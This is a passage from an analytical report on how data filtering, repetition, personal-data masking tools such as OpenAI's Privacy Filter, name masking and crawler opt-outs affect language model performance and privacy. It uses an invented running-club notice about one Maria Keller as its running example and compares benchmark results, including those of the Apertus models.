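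The crossing points of 3.9 × 10^25 and 10^30 differ so much mainly because they concern different text. At the lower one, a developer should stop discarding pages from a pool that others have already cleaned, while at the higher one it should stop cleaning the crawl at all and add back the 87 percent of tokens that the RefinedWeb rules remove. Mohri and colleagues also set a harder test, in which unfiltered text had to beat the best result that filtered text could achieve with any amount of training, whereas BETR compared filters at equal compute. BETR's second crossing point is also near 10^30, but this is probably a coincidence, since it concerns pages that have already passed the RefinedWeb rules.

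A developer with 10^26 FLOPs therefore can't use the Stanford study to argue that it needs the unfiltered web. It would need about 10,000 times more compute to make that argument, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited. The case for keeping most of a cleaned pool is stronger but still uncertain. At 10^26 FLOPs, the best share to keep is 100 percent under BETR's first formula and 26 percent under its second.

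Better algorithms could move the crossing points to lower compute. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that many recent gains came from algorithms rather than more compute. If a new method lets 10^26 FLOPs achieve what now takes 10^27, a model may also be able to use more low-scoring text than these formulas predict. But some algorithmic gains may come from better filters or from ways to learn more from less text.

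### How compute can replace text

A developer that removes text can repeat what remains. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measured how much repeated text is worth, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the result: up to about four passes do almost as well as fresh text, useful gains continue to about 16, and they end at around 40. The original study expressed this through the effective amount of data:

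D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R*, which the researchers estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Four passes through 4 trillion tokens are worth about 15 trillion unique tokens, and forty passes are worth only about 60 trillion.

Suppose a developer deletes a fifth of a 10-trillion-token corpus to protect privacy. It could still train on 10 trillion tokens by going through the remaining 8 trillion 1.25 times. According to the formula, this is equivalent to training on about 9.98 trillion fresh tokens, so the predicted effect on loss is negligible. This estimate applies only to text in general, because repetition cannot restore facts that appeared only on the deleted pages. Repetition also gives the model more opportunities to memorize any personal data that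 remains.

Repetition has to be spread fairly evenly. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found that repeating a small part of the training data can make a model worse at predicting new text. Going through the whole corpus four times is therefore safer than repeating 1 percent of it hundreds of times.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) investigated how well a model can be trained on a fixed amount of text when computing power is unlimited, starting with 200 million tokens of web text. The usual approach of repeating the text more times and adding parameters eventually fails because the model overfits, meaning it learns the quirks of its training documents and gets worse at predicting new ones.

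Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and so makes the model less likely to fit those quirks. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They also used ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starting points.

With stronger weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens matched what the usual approach would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. An ensemble of five such models raised the multiple to 3.75, so the usual approach would need about 750 million tokens to match it. Extrapolating to unlimited model and ensemble sizes raised these figures to 2.29 and 5.17. Curves fitted to repeat experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens predict similar savings for larger datasets.

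These savings require a great deal of compute. Training the ensemble of five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly 10,000 times the compute needed to train on 200 million tokens under the 20-token rule. Each model also had about seven parameters per unique token, while frontier models are trained on hundreds of tokens per active parameter.

Under the 20-token rule, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^25 FLOPs, so a developer with 10^26 FLOPs has little left over. If the developer cut its corpus to 1.5 trillion tokens, it would have about 150 times the compute the rule requires, and could use the excess for larger models, more passes over the data and ensembles. Nobody has shown that this would preserve a frontier model's capabilities, and 150 times is still much less than the surplus Kim and colleagues used.

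An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but the developer can train one small model on text the ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues used this method, called distillation, to replace an ensemble of eight models with one model the size of a single member. The distilled model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

The researchers' largest saving came from continuing to train an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks with 4 billion tokens, while the standard method reached 39.2 percent with 73 billion. Part of what they count as a 17.5-fold saving came from better tuning, since smaller training batches alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Llama had also already finished its original pretraining, so the result is weak evidence of how much text a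 model needs when trained from scratch.

Researchers are still looking for ways to train on the same text repeatedly without overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the input during training helps, and helps larger models more. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests related ways of altering the text on each pass. If such methods work at frontier scale, developers will find it harder to argue that they need a particular set of pages just to have enough tokens.

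### What small experiments miss

A developer deciding whether to delete a category of text will usually compare small models trained with and without it. Based on these studies, that comparison could underestimate how much deletion would hurt a full-size model. The small model may be unable to learn from the deleted text, like the 15-million-parameter model that did better with almost any filter. A short run may also end before it uses up the remaining text, whereas a full-size run would have to repeat that text or use lower-quality pages.

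The first problem can also affect a single subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed a chosen domain from the training text. To measure the effect, they calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the filtered model's loss on that domain. As compute increased, the filtered models improved more slowly on the domain than ordinary models did, so the gap widened.

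Suppose an ordinary model's loss on a subject is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is training compute, a filtered model's is proportional to C^-0.04, and the two losses are equal at 10^18 FLOPs. At 10^20 FLOPs, the filtered model matches an ordinary one trained with 2.5 times less compute on that subject. At 10^24, it matches one trained with 16 times less. This widening gap is an advantage if the subject is private addresses, which the developer doesn't want the model to predict. But if the developer removed every first-person account of illness, the model may fall further behind on a subject its users care about.

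Small experiments can also overestimate the harm from deleting data. A 1-billion-parameter model needed one pass through a pool of 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat RefinedWeb, but ten passes through a pool of 10 billion. A test on only the smallest pool would have suggested that discarded text becomes useful much sooner than it does. Shrinking the corpus in proportion to the training run keeps the number of passes realistic but leaves the model too small. It is safer to repeat the comparison at several sizes and see whether the gap grows, which also provides better evidence under the necessity test.

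A looser quality filter also makes it harder to replace pages removed for privacy. A developer that already keeps the whole pool has no lower-scoring pages left to use instead, so it must repeat text, train on less or find another source.

However, none of these studies removed text because it was about people. The RefinedWeb rules mostly remove text that is not in English, too repetitive or badly formed. They would probably keep the running club's notice about Maria Keller, since it is ordinary English prose. Her diagnosis would then be in both the filtered and the unfiltered corpus, so comparing models trained on each would not show whether either model needed it. The case for looser filters is also a case for keeping more text, and editing out Keller's details would hardly reduce the amount.

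## What masking names and identifiers costs

Masking replaces the words that identify a person and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. The loss formula is based on the number of tokens, not their content, so measuring how masking affects a model's capabilities requires experiments. The effect depends on how much the developer masks.

### Three strengths of masking

Suppose the running club's notice reads:

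> Our treasurer, Maria Keller, will run the Lakeside Half-Marathon on 14 June, her first since her diagnosis with multiple sclerosis. Maria teaches chemistry at the only secondary school in Millbrook. To sponsor her, write to maria.keller@example.org.

A developer could mask only text with a fixed pattern, such as email addresses. It could also use a model to identify private people's names from context, or replace every named entity, including places, organizations and events. The table shows the likely results.

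| Method | Masked notice |
|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Our treasurer, Maria Keller, will run the Lakeside Half-Marathon on 14 June, her first since her diagnosis with multiple sclerosis. Maria teaches chemistry at the only secondary school in Millbrook. To sponsor her, write to EMAIL. |
| Context-aware detection | Our treasurer, PERSON, will run the Lakeside Half-Marathon on 14 June, her first since her diagnosis with multiple sclerosis. PERSON teaches chemistry at the only secondary school in Millbrook. To sponsor her, write to EMAIL. |
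| Every named entity | Our treasurer, PERSON-12, will run the EVENT-40 on 14 June, her first since her diagnosis with multiple sclerosis. PERSON-77 teaches chemistry at the only secondary school in PLACE-5. To sponsor her, write to maria.keller@example.org. |

The diagnosis remains in the text every time, and after context-aware masking the school and the job still point to Keller. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) states that no publicly available name tagger catches descriptions that require an understanding of language to recognize, such as an account of someone's appearance. Replacing every entity protects Keller better because it hides the town. But an email address is not usually considered a named entity, so the developer would also have to mask text that matches certain patterns.

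Pattern masking removes very little useful text. At the rates auditors found in C4, email addresses and phone numbers appear about 180 times per million tokens, which is less than 0.2 percent of the text even at ten tokens each, and an assistant rarely has a good reason to recite them. Developers can also keep part of an identifier. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes how the developers of the Korean model HyperCLOVA kept the dialing codes of phone numbers and the domains of email addresses. They also kept the age and gender encoded in national registration numbers, which is riskier because these details can help identify someone when the rest of the document has already narrowed down who it could be.

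Pattern matching works badly for names. *TIDES* (2026), which presents a dataset of group interactions in English and Korean, reports that pattern matching had a false-positive rate of 91 percent when used to remove personal information from the Korean text. The language model that replaced it did much better, but its output still needed 375 corrections by hand in about 49,000 segments.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

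In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that uses context to find personal information. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, so it needs relatively little compute to process large amounts of text. It detects eight categories: private individuals' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, and also account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

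OpenAI built the filter from a small language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that labels each token. The labels mark where an identifier begins, continues and ends. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the filter less likely to mask only part of a name. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less.

OpenAI reports that the filter finds 98.04 percent of the personal text (recall) in PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text, and that 94.04 percent of the text it masks is personal (precision).

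OpenAI Privacy Filter finds fewer identifiers when the text gives fewer clues. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on short English examples. The filter found 86 percent of identifiers that followed a clue such as "my home landline number is", 71 percent of those that came before the clue, and 58 percent of those with no clue. Even with a clue in front, it found only 41 percent of private addresses. It also tends to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so people whose names are rare in its training data get less protection.

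Independent results are lower still. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the model on 32 benchmarks. On synthetic medical questions, recall was 82 percent and precision only 32 percent. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Uppala counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly, while OpenAI's headline figures are scored token by token. The medical benchmark also labels only information about the person asking, so correctly masking a relative's information counts as an error.

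Uppala's most worrying result is that the filter did far worse on names in other scripts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.40 on English names, 0.04 on Farsi and 0.03 on Ukrainian. The names come from encyclopedic and news text, and many belong to public figures, whom the filter is meant to leave alone. That may lower all the scores, but it can hardly explain the difference between languages. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, recall was 86 percent for Arabic and 89 percent for Russian. A developer would have to test the filter on its own web data before relying on either set of results.

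Benchmark labels are disputed. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabeled a dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k using stricter definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59 to 86 percent of the examples that were positive under at least one set of labels were positive only under the original set. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing else in the sentence suggests one. When two language models judged a sample of these disagreements, they chose the new labels about 70 percent of the time.

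OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as one part of a privacy system and warns that it is not an anonymization tool or proof of legal compliance. None of the filter's eight categories covers health, religion or politics, and de Bourcy and colleagues explain that it often keeps context that is not strongly linked to a person. The filter's treatment of Keller's notice would therefore be intended.

OpenAI (2025) said that, as of August 2025, it used an in-house tool, also called Privacy Filter, to mask personal information before pretraining. When it released the public model in 2026, it said that it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. These practices make it harder for another developer to argue that a frontier model needs private phone numbers and addresses. But OpenAI did not say in either statement how much text it masks or how its models would have performed without masking.

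### Errors at 15 trillion tokens

Even a low error rate produces many errors in a frontier-sized corpus. No audit has counted the private identifiers in a corpus that large. If we assume 1,000 per million tokens, about a quarter of the rate of names in C4, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 billion private identifiers. At an assumed three tokens each, they would take up 45 billion tokens.

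With 98.04 percent recall, the filter would miss 294 million of them. Someone whose name appears on 200 different pages would still be named on about four. With the 82 percent recall from Uppala's medical test, the filter would miss 2.7 billion.

The amount of useful text that the filter masks by mistake depends on how its precision carries over to web pages. If precision stays at 94.04 percent, every 100 correctly masked tokens come with about 6.3 wrongly masked ones:

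44.1 billion × (5.96 / 94.04) ≈ 2.8 billion tokens

This is probably too optimistic, because wrong masks come from ordinary text, and a web corpus has far more of it per identifier than a benchmark does. If a tenth of the benchmark's tokens are personal, then of every 1,000 tokens the filter would correctly mask 98 and wrongly mask 6.2 of the other 900, a false alarm rate of 0.69 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly mask 103 billion tokens in the web corpus, and its precision would fall to 30 percent.

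| | Benchmark recall and precision hold | Lower recall, constant false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private identifiers missed | 294 million | 2.7 billion |
| Tokens wrongly masked | 2.8 billion | 103 billion |
| Share of corpus wrongly masked | 0.02% | 0.7% |

Even deleting 103 billion tokens at random would raise the loss predicted by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula by less than 0.0002. A developer can therefore set the filter to mask too much rather than too little with little harm to the model, at least from the reduction in text.

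The filter's mistakes follow patterns, however. De Bourcy and colleagues report that the things it wrongly masks include public entities, locations and harmless strings in code. OpenAI's demonstration masks the date of a product launch, although the filter's definition of a private date covers only dates that identify a private person. In a test on software, only 75 percent of what the filter masked as secrets was secret. Such mistakes do more harm in code than in prose, because a program with a placeholder in the wrong place may no longer run. A developer could use separate settings for code, news and forum posts.

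### Placeholders in the model's answers

A model trained on placeholders may learn to write them. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) describes an experiment on medical and legal conversations where the assistant had to use invented personal details, for instance to edit an email to a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the original conversations and another on a version in which Microsoft's Presidio had masked the personal details.

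Masking did little damage by the usual measures. Perplexity rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. But when a task required personal details, the model trained on masked text often wrote a placeholder instead of the name or date. Only 64 percent of its medical answers and 85 percent of its legal answers were free of placeholders, compared with all of the answers from the model trained on unmasked text. The masking tool, Presidio, also missed nearly half of the locations and mistook some drug quantities for dates of birth.

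The conversations were designed to depend on personal details, so this is close to a worst case. Realistic substitutes might avoid the problem. The *TIDES* team replaced names with invented ones such as Alex and Jordan, which leaves ordinary sentences for a model to learn from. Some evidence suggests this works in training. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier study of a Swedish clinical model, which found almost no change in performance after the model's developers replaced identifiers in the training data with pseudonyms.

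### Replacing every named entity

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) ran the most extreme test in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They removed nearly all names from the pretraining text because they wanted a model that relies on the documents it receives rather than on remembered facts.

The masking software looked for 11 types of entity: people, nationalities and other groups, buildings, organizations, countries and cities, other locations, products, events, works of art, laws and languages. It replaced each entity with its type and an arbitrary identifier, which stayed the same within a document but not across documents. It left dates and numbers in place. A manual check of 50 documents suggested that the software caught about 87 percent of the names.

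The researchers then trained pairs of models with the same design and amount of data, one on the original text and one on the masked text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, and the longest run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models after 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
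| LAMA (factual statements), closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages), closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.7 | 79.2 |

The masked models almost completely lost closed-book recall, the ability to answer from the parameters alone, but they did better than the unmasked models when both could read the relevant evidence. They also kept their general language skills. On SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tests, the average for a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 64.4 to 65.8 with masking, although its score on a test of word meanings fell from 61.2 to 58.8.

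A developer that judged masking by loss alone would reject it for a reason that has little to do with capability. Loss on held-out text was 0.95 for the ordinary model and 2.26 for the masked one, a much larger gap than between any two filters in the earlier experiments. But the models were predicting different text, and no model can predict which arbitrary identifier a document will use first.

The gains should be discounted somewhat. The models were too small and too briefly trained to handle the tests without help, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on every benchmark's training questions. For the masked models, they also masked the test questions and passages, then restored the names in the answers. This may make a reading test easier, because the model can copy a placeholder instead of spelling out an unfamiliar name. When the researchers left the names in, the masked model's score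 on FEVER, a fact-checking test, fell from 93.8 to 89.6, still higher than any ordinary model's score in their main comparison.

Masking names in the questions could also exaggerate the loss of knowledge, since no model can say where PERSON-74 was born. But the researchers report the same average closed-book score, 2.9 percent, when they left the names in, which suggests that the model had stored very little.

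Masking also has to start early to have much effect. When an ordinary model continued training on masked text, its score on closed-book questions fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent. Masking just half of the detected names from the start reduced the score to 20.9 percent.

The experiment masks far more than a developer would need to mask to protect people. Data protection law gives no reason to mask France, the Red Cross or the French language. The sharp drop in recall is therefore closer to an upper limit on the loss from masking only private persons than to an estimate of it. Cohen and colleagues did not train a model with only private names masked. Their longest run also used less than 1/700 as much text as a 15-trillion-token corpus contains, and they leave open whether the pattern would hold at that scale.

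### Moving facts into a database

If a model reasons well without stored facts, a developer could keep the facts outside the model. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used software to mark facts in Wikipedia text and copy them into a database of 54.6 million entries, such as "Napoleon, birthplace: Ajaccio". In pretraining, the looked-up facts appeared in the text but the model did not have to predict them, so training did little to make the model memorize them. Instead, it learned to write a database query whenever it needed a fact.

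A model with 382 million parameters got 31.9 percent of its statements right when writing biographies, compared with 14.0 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reached 34.0 percent.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to general web text. Its database stores short passages instead of fixed entries, and the model searches it with its internal state rather than a written query. A 360-million-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified with a database of about 240 million Wikipedia passages, and 0.5 with the database switched off. An ordinary model of the same size scored 1.3. On tests of language understanding, the *Co-LMLM* model did about as well as the ordinary one.

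Some facts still end up in the parameters. On another test, the model completed 55 percent of factual statements correctly with its database and 33 percent without it. The models are also tiny. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers 55.2 percent of SimpleQA Verified questions from its parameters.

The main attraction for data minimization is that a developer can delete entries from the database. When Feldman and colleagues removed the relevant passages in a standard test of forgetting, statistical tests could no longer distinguish the model from one that had never trained on them. If the same worked at frontier scale, people could effectively object after training as well as before. A developer could also leave private individuals out of the database from the start.

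But a database that includes them is still an easily searchable collection of personal data. If it held a passage about Keller's diagnosis, anyone with access could look it up, whereas a single notice might leave no usable trace in an ordinary model. The developer would also have to find every passage about her before deleting them. The link from each passage to its source document helps, but not if the document describes her without naming her.

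### Which abilities depend on facts about people

Masking mainly threatens tasks where the answer is a fact about someone. A biography needs dates and positions, a news summary needs to say who resigned, and a lawyer may need the name of a case. A model can still do much of this work if it receives the documents, but it can't answer from memory. Questions about history are less affected, because the GDPR doesn't cover the personal data of dead people.

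Mathematics and code rarely require facts about living people, and Deußer and colleagues left both out of their tests because such tasks typically contain no personal information. However, software that replaces every personal name might replace "Gauss" or "Dijkstra" in the name of a theorem or algorithm, hiding a term the model needs. A filter that targets private persons should leave these names alone.

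The risk of weakening a model's reasoning is a good argument against deleting text about people, but a much weaker one against masking, which removes only the names and keeps the story. News reports, court cases and forum posts show how motives, promises and mistakes lead to consequences, and a model trained without them might reason worse on other subjects too.

Cohen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how masking affects learning. Masking names improved their models' results on all three commonsense tests. In their other comparisons, randomly masking words or shuffling names brought only marginal gains, so the benefit did not come merely from disrupting the text.

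Deußer and colleagues tested whether trained models need names to reason. They gave five ordinary models questions from 11 benchmarks, with and without placeholders in place of names. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, no model lost more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, changed by at most 0.03, although the problems averaged 67 entity mentions each.

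The placeholders have to distinguish one person from another. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each entity had its own consistent placeholder, but only 0.52 when every entity had the same generic marker. The model apparently needed to link statements about the same person, but didn't need that person's identity.

Results were worse on other tests. On RGB, in which models answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Cohen and colleagues' models improved on similar tasks, probably because those models had been trained with placeholders and the ones tested here had not. Some of the loss came from masking words that were not personal information. In one question about solar eclipses, the software masked "Earth" and "Sun", and the model chose the wrong answer.

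The more capable models lost more points, but that doesn't necessarily mean frontier models depend more on names, because the losses were similar relative to the models' original scores. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 percentage points on average, about 10 percent of its original score, while the weakest model, Teuken-7B, lost 2.3 points, about 8 percent of a much lower score.

Neither study settles how masking affects models at frontier scale. A large model may learn from connections between documents, for example by linking a politician's early votes to a later decision. Cohen and colleagues' placeholders break those connections because they give the same person a new identifier in each document. That is the purpose of masking in Keller's case, but for a head of government it removes information users may reasonably expect a model to know.

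### Public figures and private persons

A developer can avoid much of this loss by masking only private persons. The GDPR protects living public figures too, but a developer can more easily show that an assistant needs to know who leads a country than who keeps a running club's accounts. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI distinguishes "a famous scientist's biography" from a private individual's contact details. De Bourcy and colleagues mention an internal version of Privacy Filter with separate labels for private and public information, so that it can recognize an official state residence as a public address.

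Software can't reliably tell public figures from private people using a single page. A local news report may refer to a mayor and a shop owner in the same way, and the shop owner may share a name with an actor. A developer could check names against a list, such as people with an encyclopedia entry, but this would mask the names of many local officials and leave unmasked the names of people who became known through a single crime or accident. The list would also need updating as people enter and leave public life.

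The distinction has to apply to facts as well as people. If Keller won a seat on the town council, an assistant might reasonably know how she voted, but standing for election would not make her diagnosis a public matter. A filter that kept her name because she was a public figure would also keep it next to her diagnosis. To protect her, the developer would have to remove the diagnosis, which requires software that recognizes sensitive facts and connects them to the right person.

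## What happens when whole sources are left out

A developer that can't reliably find the personal data on a page can leave out the whole website. This only takes a list of web addresses, but it also removes everything else on the site. If the model then scores worse, the cause may be the missing personal data or the other missing text. Researchers have tried leaving out websites that block AI crawlers, text without an open license, and everything written after a certain year.

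### Websites that block AI crawlers

Since mid-2023, more and more website owners have used their robots.txt files to refuse AI companies' crawlers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of respecting these refusals. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full corpus and one trained on the same corpus without the sites that opted out.

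Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but its archive keeps pages it saved before the site changed its rules. The researchers applied the January 2025 rules to the whole archive, which removed 8 percent of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health.

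They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten general tests, the model averaged 42.5 percent with the opted-out sites and 42.8 percent without them. For a third version they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4 percent of the remaining tokens, and the model trained on it averaged 42.6 percent.

These tests can't show much about models this small. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers per question, both main models scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing. The compliant model's slight lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-answer test on which it scored 57.5 percent against the other model's 52.2. Without Winogrande, it would trail by about 0.3 points. The experiment makes a large loss of general ability unlikely at this scale, but it can't distinguish a small loss from none.

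Both models also saw the same number of tokens, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the mix of text, not of having less of it. A developer that needs all its text would have less to train on if it left out a source, and the loss formula predicts that this shortage would increase loss by about 0.002.

The losses were clearer in specialized knowledge. On Pinocchio, a set of factual questions, the compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false claims designed to mislead models. To test subjects separately with less compute, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on compliant text and gave it a final stage of training, either on more compliant text alone or with some of the blocked sites added back. Adding ten news sites or six math and science sites made no consistent difference. Adding nine medical sites, including WebMD and JAMA Network, helped in the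 longer run.

| Test | Total training tokens | Compliant text only | With blocked medical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio, health and science questions | 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Pinocchio, health and science questions | 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 |

Adding news may have done so little partly because the news sites supplied only about 1 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion from the medical sites. In the table, the medical gap appears to grow with training, but a caption in the same paper describes the gap across Pinocchio as less prominent in the longer run, so the direction of the trend is unclear.

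A larger model has more knowledge to lose when sources are left out. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 percent when trained with the blocked sites and 27.5 percent without them, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent. Because the small model scored near chance even with the blocked sites, the experiment can't show how much of this knowledge a frontier model would lose without them.

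Copies of blocked text also remain elsewhere on the web. After the researchers removed the opted-out sites, the share of documents containing a long passage that also appears on nytimes.com fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, largely because other sites had republished the articles. They think this is why removing the news publishers did so little harm. Copies also reduce the privacy benefit. If the running club blocked crawlers but a local blog had copied its notice, Maria Keller's diagnosis would still be in the corpus.

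Opt-outs are a poor tool for data minimization because they follow the wishes of the site's owner rather than those of the people described on its pages. The blocked medical sites mostly explain diseases and treatments, so excluding them removes medical knowledge but probably few facts about identifiable patients. Personal blogs, where people write about their own illnesses, made up a larger share of the compliant corpus than of the original.

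### Apertus, a large model trained under these rules

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre applied retroactive opt-outs at a much larger scale when they developed Apertus, a family of open models. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes training models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

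They ranked websites by how much text each contributed, then took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. If a site's robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they removed all its pages from the crawls of 2013 to 2024. If they could not retrieve a site's robots.txt, they kept the site. The rule removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. A small club's website would probably not make either list, so if it started blocking crawlers after Common Crawl had saved its pages, those pages would stay in the data.

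The loss is small only if the team counts sites missing from its robots.txt database as having given permission. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team later filtered MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with images, the same kind of exclusion removed about 2 percent of it. Keeping only sites that appear in the database would have removed about 96 percent.

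Apertus 1.0's developers did little else about personal data in the training text. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers (IBANs) with markers, but left names and phone numbers alone. They skipped this step for math and code, where pattern searches produce too many false positives. The code data includes discussions from GitHub, so some contact details may remain unless the dataset's publisher had already removed them. The developers also changed the training loss to discourage the model from memorizing text word for word.

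Apertus 1.5 continues the training of the 1.0 models under the same data rules. The 8-billion-parameter model received about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model about 2 trillion, including images and audio, and both had longer post-training. The table shows scores Xu and colleagues measured for finished models, with the option to reason at length before answering turned off.

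| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Global-MMLU (many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| MATH-500 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
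| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |

The OLMo and Apertus teams publish their training data, while the developers of the three models to the right of OLMo in the table publish only the weights. Apertus 1.5 follows instructions about as well as any of them, but it is 13 points behind Qwen3.5 27B on MMLU and about 26 points behind on math and programming. Xu and colleagues did not test a closed frontier model, and Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B are mid-sized, so the gap to the frontier is probably larger than the table shows.

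### How much of the gap the data rules explain

Nobody has trained a version of Apertus without the data rules, so the compliance gap at this scale is unknown. But several comparisons suggest the rules are not the main cause, at least in math and programming.

The rules stayed the same between the two versions, but the scores rose sharply. On MATH-500, Apertus 1.0 trailed Qwen3.5 27B by 55 points, and Apertus 1.5 trails it by 26. The programming gap has also narrowed by about half. The knowledge gap has narrowed more slowly, by a third on MMLU and about an eighth on GPQA. This would be expected if better training can teach a model to solve problems but can't supply facts it has never read, though a lack of suitable training could also explain the slower progress.

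Post-training accounts for some of the difference. Before post-training, K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on the Minerva version of the MATH test, while Apertus 1.5 scored 32.7. After post-training, K2-V2 led by 72.4 to 52.9 on MATH. When models can reason at length, even the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 beats the largest Apertus by 69.1 to 21.7 on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, though it trails by 74.0 to 77.1 on MMLU. OLMo 3 is a tenth the size of that Apertus model, so what it remembers from news sites is very unlikely to explain such a large lead in math.

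Xu and colleagues also identify problems unrelated to data rules. The learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, was probably too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, since doubling it worked better in their tests. They halved that model's planned token budget for version 1.5 to free computing time for their next project. They stopped reinforcement learning while scores were still rising, especially for the smaller model.

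Total compute is a less obvious explanation for the gap with Qwen3.5 27B. Pretraining the larger Apertus took about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs across both versions, by the rule C = 6ND (compute is six times parameters times training tokens). A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 44 trillion tokens to use as much. Qwen3.5 27B may still have benefited from compute spent on larger models, for example if it was trained on their answers. Frontier developers may use ten or more times as much compute as Apertus did, so compute probably explains more of the gap with their models.

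Most of the gap between Apertus and Qwen3.5 27B exists before post-training, when Qwen leads by 84.9 to 67.0 on a version of MMLU. Some of this could come from data that the Apertus rules exclude. Those rules go well beyond honoring opt-outs, which removed 8 percent of the English text. The team also uses only openly available datasets, rejects paywalled sources, and excludes data licensed only for noncommercial or research use. Other developers may have bought books and journals or generated more synthetic text.

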